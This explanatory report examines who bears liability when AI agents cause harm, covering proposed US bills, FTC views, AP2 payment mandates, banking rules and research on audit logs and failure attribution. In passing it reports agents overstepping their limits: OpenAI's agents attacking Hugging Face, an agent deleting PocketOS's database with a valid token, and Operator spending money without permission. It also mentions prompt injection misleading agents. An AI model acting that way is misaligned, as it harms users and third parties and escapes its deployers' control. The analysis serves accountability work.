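Representative Lori Trahan released her draft AI liability proposal in early October. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

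Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act* on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but he had published a draft in June. The bill is largely about competition. It would require large online platforms to let consumers use outside agents to shop or manage their accounts, and in return those agents' providers would accept duties they couldn't waive by contract. Warner's office also describes an FTC registry of "trusted, secure" agents, from which the agency could quickly remove bad ones.

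The bill doesn't specify who pays when a registered agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The agent's records might show exactly how this happened, but the bill wouldn't determine whether the user, the hotel or the provider bears the cost. The AI LEAD Act does determine who pays, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the records that a claimant would need.

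### The 400 refunds under these proposals

The AI LEAD Act at first looks promising for the retailer because it counts financial injury as harm. The retailer could argue that a reasonable agent would have stopped to ask a person after, say, its twentieth defective order of the night. The bill's definition of an AI system is also broad enough to cover the supplier's lookup tool.

But the retailer probably couldn't sue. The bill lets the Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals bring a case. It doesn't list companies, although one of its headings refers to "harm to business or consumer". The omission may be a drafting mistake. As written, the bill would let a shopkeeper trading in her own name sue over the refunds, but not a company with the same loss.

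The retailer could also be the developer of its own approval policy, in which case the protections for deployers wouldn't cover mistakes in that policy. The definition of an AI system covers software that makes decisions by any computational method, "whether dynamic or static", which seems to include a rule engine with a $500 limit. The definition of a developer includes anyone who codes or owns such a system for their own commercial use.

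Suppose instead that the agent had wrongly charged 400 customers $490 each. Because they are individuals, they could sue as a class. If they sued both the agent's developer and the retailer, a court would have to dismiss the retailer from the federal claim if the developer could pay and the retailer had neither modified nor intentionally misused the agent. Choosing a limit in the settings probably wouldn't count as modification or intentional misuse, so the operations manager's failure to cap the total wouldn't matter unless the court treated the policy as a separate AI system. If the developer was insolvent, the retailer would be liable in its place for up to $196,000, with little chance of recovering the money. Either way, the customers could still sue the retailer under state law.

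The Hawley–Murphy bill wouldn't apply to the refunds or the charges, because the agent didn't break into anything. It might matter in a case like PocketOS, where the agent misused a token. But that token was valid and belonged to the agent's own user, so a court might not treat the deletion as hacking.

Trahan's draft would help the overcharged customers, who could recover from the developer without proving that it was careless. It might not help the retailer with the original refunds, because the retailer was using the agent and may not count as a third party. The draft would also have to specify which company counts as the developer when one builds the model and another builds the agent.

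### Relying on existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Trump and many congressional Republicans also worry that regulation would help China overtake the United States.

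Bessent's argument depends on creators being liable, which isn't settled. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law". This is a good reason to pass a liability law rather than rely on existing law. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, also wants developers to be liable, but argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026) that this is no reason to reject regulation. A rule can require a safeguard before anything goes wrong, as the market access rule does for brokers.

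Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more optimistic about existing law. He told a Senate hearing that courts have adapted old liability principles to new situations for centuries, and that state tort law and the FTC's powers could both apply to agents. But he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so his testimony only partly supports the administration.

On October 9, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It didn't specify any consequences for companies that don't, and a victim who wants compensation still needs a legal claim.

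### Ferguson's refusal to blame the agent

*The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson's view that human operators, rather than the tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI. On this view, an agent is no more an independent wrongdoer than any other software a company runs. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, points out that consumer protection law can cover what an agent does even if criminal hacking law can't. The FTC can act against a practice that causes consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid, without proving that anyone intended the injury.

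Ferguson took a narrower view of developers' responsibility in 2024, when he was an FTC commissioner. He dissented when the agency penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool exceeded the FTC's authority and could discourage innovation.

His two positions are compatible. A customer who posts fake reviews has chosen to deceive people, but nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Most accidents with agents fall between these two cases. A deployer gives the agent a legitimate task but too much access, and the agent does something the deployer never wanted. Ferguson's principle rules out blaming the agent, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the developer and the deployer.

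The FTC's powers are also of limited use to victims. The agency protects consumers, so a company that loses money may not qualify for its help. In 2021 the Supreme Court restricted the agency's ability to recover money for consumers through the courts. The FTC has more power to change how companies behave. Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* that the agency opened an investigation into leading AI firms in September.

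### Strict liability for developers

Weil has argued in his academic work that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable, because negligence law leaves too much of the risk with the public. Nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, so a developer could take every precaution a court would recognise and still release a dangerous system. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the remaining harm, giving it a reason to look for better safeguards or delay a release.

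One of Haykel's examples fits this argument. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had designed safeguards to make the agent ask before irreversible actions such as payments, but the safeguards failed. To recover his money by suing for negligence, the reporter would have had to show what OpenAI should have done differently. Under strict liability, he wouldn't have had to show that, though he might still have needed a law that covers financial loss.

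Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. In most American states, though, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was locked. Weil would treat advanced AI similarly, as an activity that remains dangerous even when people take care.

The main objection is that strict liability could drive useful products off the market. Suppose an agent earns its developer $300,000 a year before any claims, and causes $400,000 of harm to outsiders despite every precaution a court would demand. An unusual safeguard costing $150,000 would halve the harm:

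| | Developer pays for this harm | Developer doesn't pay for this harm |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without the safeguard | –$100,000 | $300,000 |
| Profit with the safeguard | –$50,000 | $150,000 |

If the developer doesn't have to pay for the harm, it will skip the safeguard. Skipping it might be negligent under the Hand test, but a victim would have to know about the safeguard and prove what it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the developer would add the safeguard but still lose $50,000 a year, so it might withdraw the agent. If users get $500,000 of benefit beyond what they pay, withdrawing the agent would leave society worse off, because its total benefits would far exceed its costs.

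The developer might avoid this by charging users another $50,000 in total, which they could easily afford. The objection is therefore weaker for a company with paying customers than for one that gives its models away, since the latter can't pass the cost on to users and may have little control over how they use the models.

Other critics would hold users more responsible. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would protect developers from civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI for clients, provided the developers publish certain information about their systems. The professionals would remain responsible for their own work. Holding users responsible makes sense when they can understand and control the risk. In the refund example, the retailer could easily have capped total refunds, and it knew much better than the developer how many refunds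 were normal.

The argument doesn't work for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had no customer who could have set a better limit. Strict developer liability therefore suits that kind of breach better than it suits the refunds. Like the EU directive, it would give retailers less reason to write sensible approval policies. A court could reduce a careless retailer's compensation, but under the AI LEAD Act it would often dismiss deployers from the case.

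Haykel also considers giving developers immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, or compensating victims from a scheme that doesn't assign fault. Immunity could make developers more open about their failures, but it would leave victims with nothing when an audited agent still caused harm. A compensation scheme would pay victims faster than a lawsuit. To preserve firms' incentive to be careful, it would have to charge more to those whose agents cause more harm.

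## Signed mandates for payments made by agents

Senator Warner's bill would make the providers of shopping agents keep records, but it wouldn't specify who pays for a bad purchase. Payment companies have begun to develop their own records and rules. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, and in April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure login. AP2 records a customer's approval in a mandate, a digitally signed document that a shop and a payment company can check before an agent's purchase goes through.

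Signed mandates for agent payments are mostly still new. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, and its users approve each payment themselves, for instance with Face ID, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) from Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but hasn't given a date.

### What each party signs

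The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits the customer's approval into two documents. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, and the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

If the customer is present, they see the finished basket on a screen run by ordinary code, not a language model, and approve it, typically with a fingerprint or face scan. If they will be absent, they sign limits in advance instead. These can name the acceptable items, shops, cards and dates, and set a maximum price. They also specify which agent may use the mandate. When the agent finds a basket within those limits, it signs a second pair of mandates on the customer's behalf.

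| Document | Who signs if the customer is present | Who signs if the customer is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the goods and the payment | Nobody, as none are needed | Customer, in advance |
| Basket, with items and price | Shop | Shop |
| Acceptance of that basket and payment | Customer | Agent |
| Receipts | Shop and payment processor | Shop and payment processor |

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how hashes link these documents. The final checkout and payment mandates both contain a hash of the shop's signed basket, so nobody can attach the payment to different goods. If the agent signed them, each mandate also contains a hash of the limits it relies on.

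A mandate that a customer signs in advance is an approval policy. The customer is its author, at least formally, but the agent drafts the text. The shop and the company that holds the customer's card details then run software that approves each purchase under the mandate.

Customers can therefore make the same mistake as the operations manager who capped each refund but not the total. AP2 lets a customer authorise repeated purchases without setting an overall budget or limiting their number. If a mandate allows "on demand" purchases of up to $120 each and sets neither limit, total spending is uncapped until the mandate expires.

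### Running shoes under $120

Suppose Ben, who wears a size 10, asks his agent for "running shoes under $120". The agent drafts a mandate listing four models from two shops, with a maximum price of $119.99, but uses the item numbers for size 9. Ben approves it with his fingerprint and goes to work. That afternoon one of the shops cuts the price of a listed model to $118 in a clearance sale that allows no returns.

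1. The shop signs a basket containing one pair in size 9 for $118, with its no-returns policy.
2. The agent signs the mandates accepting that basket.
3. The company that holds Ben's card details checks that the shop is on his list and that $118 is within his limit. It then releases a payment token for this purchase.
4. The shop's software checks that the item number is on Ben's list.
5. The payment processor checks that the token matches the basket and takes the money.

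Every check passes, and Ben receives shoes that he can neither wear nor return.

The agent got the size wrong when it drafted the mandate, and Ben might not have been able to notice. In the sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shoe's title in the customer's mandate omits the size, which appears only inside the item number. The basket that the shop signs later has the full description, including the size, but an absent customer doesn't see it.

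The mandate couldn't easily have ruled out a final sale either. The first version of AP2 let customers specify that a purchase must be refundable. It also had a field called "Prompt Playback" that recorded, in plain language, how the agent understood the request. In the current version, the agent is still supposed to repeat the request back to the customer, but none of the standard limits covers refunds or keeps a record of that exchange. A developer could add a limit that covers refunds, but a shop whose software didn't recognise it would have to treat the check as failed. The shop could then ask Ben to approve the basket himself.

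### What the signatures prove

| Question in a dispute | Do the signed documents answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who approved the limits? | Yes, if Ben's own key signed them |
| What was the maximum price? | Yes, $119.99 |
| What did the shop offer? | Yes, size 9 at $118 with no returns |
| Which agent accepted the offer? | Yes, the one whose key Ben's mandate named |
| What size did Ben want? | No |
| Did the agent choose reasonably among the shoes on sale? | No |
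| Did a web page mislead the agent? | No |

Even the first answer depends on who holds the signing key. AP2 allows the agent's provider to hold it and sign after Ben approves the mandate on the provider's own screen. The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for his consent. If Ben denies approving it, the main evidence against him comes from the company whose agent made the mistake.

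AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. The limits work well for financial losses. Under this mandate, a hostile web page could cost Ben at most $119.99, and only on listed items from listed shops. But if prompt injection had led the agent to choose size 9, the signatures would look the same as if the agent had been careless.

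TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* retells a more expensive example from the law firm Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller. The ticket satisfies every limit, but it is useless because the passenger has only one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck their bags.

### Does a mistaken purchase count as authorised?

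In the United States, the answer depends partly on how Ben paid. Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid accounts and bank transfers. As Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer made it "without actual authority" and the consumer got no benefit from it. If the consumer gave someone the card, code or other means of access, the definition excludes transfers by that person.

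This exclusion is harsh even when a human makes the payment. If a consumer lends a card to a co-worker who spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the co-worker may no longer use it. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, so that a payment is presumed authorised even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Under that reasoning, Ben would bear the whole $118. If the payment were instead treated as unauthorised and he had reported it within two business days, he would lose at most $50.

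The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, considers the law less settled. It wrote in January 2026 that existing consumer rules have an "uncertain application" to these payments. One uncertainty is whether an AI agent is a "person" who can have authority. This uncertainty may not help Ben, because if the agent counts as a person, he authorised it to buy the listed shoes, and if it is only a tool, he arguably made the payment himself.

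The uncertainty matters more if an agent overspends. Suppose the checks failed and Ben's agent paid $180. His mandate would prove that he never authorised that amount, but the bank could argue that he had given the agent the means to pay, like the person who lent a card to a co-worker. Ben could reply that he had permitted one purchase within a limit, which is different from handing over a card.

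Banks must also correct certain "errors", including incorrect transfers, and Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability The AI Bought That Not Me* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly cover the losses from agents' mistakes. Ben's case does not seem to involve an error, because his bank sent the right amount to the right shop.

Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a cardholder can still dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. Ben's shop delivered exactly what it had described, so he would have to argue that he never accepted the shoes, perhaps by sending them straight back. The shop would answer with his signed mandate, and could add that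 American law lets programs form contracts that nobody has reviewed.

### Visa and American Express

AP2 leaves payment networks to decide who bears a loss, and provides the mandates as evidence. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, the first version had an illustrative liability table, which separated wrong choices that the user had approved from those they hadn't. The current documentation has no such table.

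Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow reports that the October edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any actions taken by the agent's provider. Providers must use only the criteria that the cardholder set and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify providers. The rules create no separate procedure for disputes about agents, and cardholders keep whatever rights federal law gives them.

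In an April 14 press release, American Express committed to start protecting eligible customers "from charges related to AI agent error" at some point in the future. The customer must have authorised the agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated intent. On its website, the company limits the promise to registered agents, and terms and conditions will apply.

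The difference could affect how good the agents become. Suppose agents make a million purchases and 1% go wrong in the way Ben's did. Under Visa's rule, 10,000 people lose $118 each, and very few will think the money worth pursuing. Under the American Express promise, one company loses $1.18 million and has a reason to turn away agents that often make mistakes.

American Express will still have to tell an agent's error from a customer's change of mind, and a mandate like Ben's doesn't contain the evidence needed to do that. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* lists what the card dispute system doesn't yet collect: what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request, and why it chose one option over another.

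Other networks and processors have mostly avoided the question. Mastercard's published principles for agent payments call for clear intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but don't specify who is liable. The division of liability between merchants, card issuers and agent platforms "remains largely unresolved" beyond straightforward fraud, according to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*.

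### Quick disputes and broad terms

The case for signed mandates is strongest when the customer and the shop disagree. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without a reporter's permission, a shop that required mandates would have found none and refused the sale. If the customer did sign, the shop can prove it in minutes and avoid losing both the goods and the money when the customer regrets the purchase. It would be unfair to make Ben's shop refund him because his agent misjudged his size, since the shop did nothing wrong.

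The objection is that signed mandates make disputes quick because consumers lose them. A signature counts as proof of consent even when the request is vague, and a vaguer mandate covers more mistakes. AP2 doesn't require a list of items, so Ben could have signed little more than a price limit, which would also have authorised a $118 pair of children's shoes. He could protect himself by specifying the size, the width and the right to return, but people use agents to avoid that work. If they sign a mandate every day, many will read them about as carelessly as Anthropic's testers read their permission prompts.

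Both arguments are sound because they concern different disputes. A mandate is good evidence in a dispute between Ben and the shop, but it shouldn't settle a claim by Ben against the agent's provider, which could have prevented the mistake by having the agent ask for his size. Goodwin considers disputes with banks largely settled and writes that disputes with the platform are "where the real risk lives". Ben's claim against the provider would depend on its terms, and hardly anyone goes to arbitration over $118. In June 2026, ConductAtlas advised consumers to choose the lowest available spending cap and to check the arbitration clauses before linking a card to an agent.

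### What regulators have said

American regulators have not yet ruled on any of this. Chargeflow found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation E, as of November 2026. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, had asked the bureau in March to update the regulation so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed. Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller listed liability among the open problems in September. The same month, FTC Chairman Ferguson said it was not the time for new laws on agents, and that audit trails show what really happened. In Ben's case, AP2's trail would not show the part that matters, which is how "running shoes" became size 9.

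Britain's Treasury has asked whether its rules on consent and on who pays need to change for agent payments. The consultation closed on October 6, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

The European Commission went further on November 11, when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act. Consumers would choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a set price), or none. If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, it would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer had chosen. Consumers would also keep their ordinary rights when an agent buys for them. This would matter most for Ben, because people in the EU can return most online purchases, including clearance shoes, within 14 days.

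## What audit records of agents can show

A fuller record than AP2's might show why Ben's agent picked size 9. Researchers have recently proposed several designs for such records, and others have tested how well people and software can find the cause of a failure by reading one.

### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues start from five questions an auditor has to answer: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is sound. Each answer depends on a different property of the record, so they derive five conditions for the record to meet.

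| Condition | What an auditor must be able to establish | How the retailer's refund log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | It lists 400 refunds without the amounts |
| Lifecycle coverage | What else happened during the run, including retries, refusals and approvals | It omits a large refund that the rule engine blocked before the agent tried a smaller one |
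| Policy checkability | Whether each action complied with the rules | It omits the limit in force |
| Responsibility attribution | The full chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started the task | It names the agent but not the lookup tool the agent relied on |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anybody has altered the record | An employee could edit an entry without leaving a trace |

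Nian and colleagues measure a log's coverage and detail separately, because a log can list every action and still lack the details an auditor needs. Suppose an auditor needs each refund's order number, amount, reason and lookup result, but the log contains only the order numbers. It covers 100% of the refunds but preserves 25% of the necessary detail.

Audit logs have four levels of integrity protection: no protection, a log that people can only add to, entries linked by hashes, and digital signatures that an outsider can check. A company can raise the level later by signing an old log, but the signature proves only that nobody has changed the log since then.

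A system counts as auditable if it meets a threshold on each condition. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting the thresholds, so two companies could both call their agents auditable and mean very different things.

### How one missing field can defeat an audit

Policy checkability covers only rules that a program can test, such as "no refund may exceed the limit in force". Checking a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and every relevant entry lacks that field, the record is always insufficient. Adding more entries without the field doesn't help, because the check needs all the required fields together.

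Suppose the retailer's operations manager raised the refund limit from $300 to $500 on the night of the 400 refunds. For each refund, the log records the amount, the time and the word "allow", but not which version of the approval policy was in force. If the old limit still applied when a $490 refund went through, the rule engine malfunctioned. If the new limit applied, the engine worked correctly and the refund went through because of the manager's decision. These explanations implicate different parties, and having 400 such entries instead of one doesn't help to choose between them.

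The missing version doesn't always matter. For example, a $900 refund would have broken both limits. But a company can't know in advance which refunds will lead to a dispute.

A separate, dated history of policy changes would often show which version of the policy approved an action, but it can be wrong. Knight Capital installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, so a history of installations would have shown the wrong version for the eighth, which caused the losses. Each audit entry should therefore record the policy version that the software applied.

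Version numbers can mislead too. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) describes a version field that goes up with every edit to a text, even when the rule stays the same. Suppose the finance head approves version 7 of the refund policy, and someone then corrects a spelling mistake, which makes it version 8. An auditor may conclude that the finance head never approved the policy in force, even though every entry in the log is accurate.

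### The evidence from three tools

Nian and colleagues support their case with results from three tools, all developed within their own group.

Agent Audit, a program that scans code for security weaknesses, reported 617 of them in six well-known open-source agent projects and classed 269 as critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These figures are only indirect evidence about audit records, because the scan didn't examine what any of the projects record. A program that runs dangerous commands could still log them perfectly. Many findings may also be false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when a later version scanned OpenClaw, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

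Aegis sits between an agent and its tools, checks each tool call, and signs a record of its decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a company could hardly argue that such records would slow its agents down. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but 48 attacks are too few to rule out a miss rate of about 6%.

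Aegis records which agent made the call and in which session, but not everyone further up the delegation chain. In the refund example, its records could leave out the people whose decisions mattered most.

The remaining experiment dealt with missing logs. A secret key set a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor with the keys could later work out which agent had written which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identities, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Picking an agent at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so a court should give very little weight to an attribution made without those identities.

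The method also measures authorship, which is only a proxy for responsibility. An agent that wrote a refund request may have been acting on a bad instruction or a false report. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet used the whole framework to audit a single working system from start to finish.

### Audit trails, provenance graphs and delegation tokens

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of a model's whole life, from its training data and tests to its deployment, later changes and incidents. Human decisions get their own entries. If a manager approves a release or waives a normal control, the entry records the manager's name, the reason, the scope and any conditions. Such an entry for the $500 limit would show who approved it and what they thought they were approving.

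One example is a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The audit trail would show which version was live and who had approved it, but the bank would still have to interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice. The design's main omission is the agent's run, with no entries for retries, handovers between agents or most of the actions an agent takes through tools.

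Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) designed *PROV-AGENT* with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. An AI agent chooses the settings for each layer using sensor data, simulations and its own earlier decisions, so one mistake can spread through the rest of the print. The system links every prompt, response, tool run and piece of data in a graph. A researcher can use it to trace a bad decision on layer 2 back to the sensor reading behind it, or forward to the layers it affected.

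For the refunds, such a graph would show how each false report led to a payment. But Souza and colleagues don't describe any record of approvals or policy decisions, or any protection against tampering. Their first implementation stores only an agent's ID and name, although the design allows for more. They demonstrated it on a workflow that imitates the printer, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished.

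*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording an agent's authority in a delegation token. The user signs the token, which names the user and the agent and can list what the agent may do. It should have an expiry date or a way to revoke it. An outside service checks the token before acting on the agent's request. If PocketOS had been able to give its agent a token that covered only web domains, and Railway had enforced it, the database would have survived. South and colleagues also expect such tokens to reduce the need for the doctrine of apparent authority, because an outsider could check what the agent was allowed to do instead of relying on appearances.

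A token doesn't show what the agent did with its permission, though it can optionally include an address for sending logs. When agents hand work to other agents, the service also needs to know about every handover. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require services to check the whole chain of handovers and would stop any agent from passing on more permission than it has. However, these chains have no standard format. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a US government standards project and industry guidance both describe this as a gap that blocks companies from adopting agents.

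The retailer could combine all three designs, but it would need to use the same identifiers in each. Otherwise it might have a signed approval for a policy and a detailed graph of a run, but no proof that the policy applied to that run.

### Finding the agent and the step that failed

Someone still has to work out from the log what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts identified the "decisive error", meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

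AI models did much worse. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) later tested FAMAS, which adapts a statistical technique from software debugging, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested a method called SOAP. The test conditions differ somewhat, but step accuracy has clearly improved:

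| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, as calculated for the FAMAS study | All | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Best method in the original study | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| FAMAS | All | 57.6% | 29.4% |
| FAMAS | Hand-built system | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| SOAP | Automatically generated systems | Not compared here | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once | Hand-built system | 59.8% | 6.9% |

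Even the best of these methods fails to identify the step more than half the time. Identifying the agent is easier, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found for every method it compared. The GPT-4o result shows why identifying the agent isn't enough for a legal claim. A claimant has to prove what the defendant did wrong, and the SOAP study concludes that an AI judge "often blames the right agent for the wrong reason".

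Some higher scores on newer benchmarks are misleading. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's designers created its 12,326 failures by inserting an error into each of many successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This gives each failure a known cause, but the inserted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that judges each step without comparing it with the rest of the run. It found 95% to 100% of the errors in the two systems that record the agent's reasoning. On one of those systems, GPT-4.1 found 58.8% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did no better.

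Natural failures are a better guide to real accidents. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty step in 30 (54.5%) of 55 such failures from another benchmark, AFTraj, while a simple word-based classifier found it in 20%. The stronger models of late 2026 may do better, but these results would not justify using an AI model's reading of a log to decide who pays.

A failure may also have no single step that made it unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by retail and airline service agents. They replayed each run to look for an action after which the task could no longer succeed. They found one in 66 failures (11%), and in only about 2% of the retail failures. Usually the agent had given up while success was still possible. The convention is to label such a failure at the point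 where the agent gave up, so a program that always named the last step, without reading anything, would be right 67% to 96% of the time on their data.

People often agree on what went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators examined each of 486 failures, and at least two agreed on 98.2% of the customer service cases and 91.9% of the programming ones. But *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. The law can also treat several mistakes as causes of the same loss, and it has no general rule that the earliest one matters most.

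All these methods choose only from the agents and steps in the log, which is their biggest limitation for assigning responsibility. The retailer's manager decided months earlier not to cap total refunds. That decision isn't a step in the agent's run, so a method could score 100% on every benchmark and still never identify the manager.

### Matching the log to a negligence claim

Suppose the retailer sues the supplier of the lookup tool for negligence, in a court that allows claims for purely financial loss. The retailer has a perfect log of the night, with every tool result, software version, policy decision and approval, all signed. It would settle only part of the case:

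| What the retailer must prove | What the log would settle | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | The agent used the supplier's tool | Contracts and sales emails showing what the supplier knew about how the retailer would use its reports |
| Breach | The tool reported every order as defective, and which version of the tool did so | The supplier's test results, and expert testimony on what a careful supplier would have tested |
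| Causation | A refund followed each report, and the $500 rule permitted it | Inspection of the goods to prove the reports false, and tests of what the agent would have done with accurate ones |
| Foreseeability | Any earlier false reports to this retailer | The supplier's bug reports, internal emails and complaints from other customers |
| Loss | The agent issued 400 refunds of $490 | Which goods really were faulty, and how much the retailer has recovered |

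The log is better evidence of the retailer's loss than of anything else, but calculating that loss still requires information from outside the log. If 12 of the 400 orders were faulty, the retailer owed those customers refunds anyway, and its loss would be $190,120 instead of $196,000.

Causation is harder to show because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". The log can still help a great deal in showing what difference the approval policy made. Because a rule engine is predictable, an expert could rerun the night's refunds with a cap on the total and show which ones the cap would have stopped.

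The agent may behave differently each time, so an expert could only estimate what it would have done with accurate reports. If it issued no wrongful refunds in 97 of 100 replays with those reports, that would probably satisfy a civil court, which normally needs to find only that something is more likely than not. But the expert would need the same model version, which the developer might have withdrawn by then.

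Breach depends mostly on evidence from outside the log. A version number shows that the supplier released an update, but not whether anybody tested it. The supplier would also blame the retailer for having no cap on total refunds. The log would name the manager who wrote the limit and the finance head who approved it. The court would need their emails and testimony to establish whether they had considered a cap, whether anyone had asked for one, and whether checking the total was part of either person's job. If the court found both companies careless, it would have to divide the loss between them.

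A good log can be used against the company that kept it, because it can show that the harm was foreseeable. Suppose the same tool had wrongly reported 30 orders as defective in March and the retailer's staff had reversed the refunds. The log would prove that the retailer knew the tool could fail and still let it trigger payments. At Citigroup, much of the comparable evidence came from an internal audit report and years of criticism by a regulator rather than from the trading records.

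### Who holds the log, and whose data it contains

The retailer may not have the log. The agent's developer might keep the record of the run on its own servers, while the tool's supplier keeps the records of what happened inside the tool. Either company could be a defendant. They may have good reasons not to share everything, such as protecting trade secrets or other customers' data, but a court may draw conclusions against a company that withholds its logs.

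Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies share signed references and hashes instead of the full records. The retailer could later verify that a log was the original, though it would still need the developer's cooperation or a court order to read it.

A chain of hashes gives less protection if one company controls all of it. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain, but the company could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. If the developer sent the latest hash to the retailer or an independent timestamping service every night, rewriting earlier entries would produce a mismatch with the hash already sent.

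Detailed logs also create privacy problems. The refund log would contain customers' names, purchases and complaints, and perhaps a record of every decision staff made. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible, redacting text and recording who looks at the logs. They also warn against using the logs to justify surveillance of workers or users. South and colleagues note that delegation tokens carry a different risk, because a company such as Google could track which services a person's agents used if it verified the tokens.

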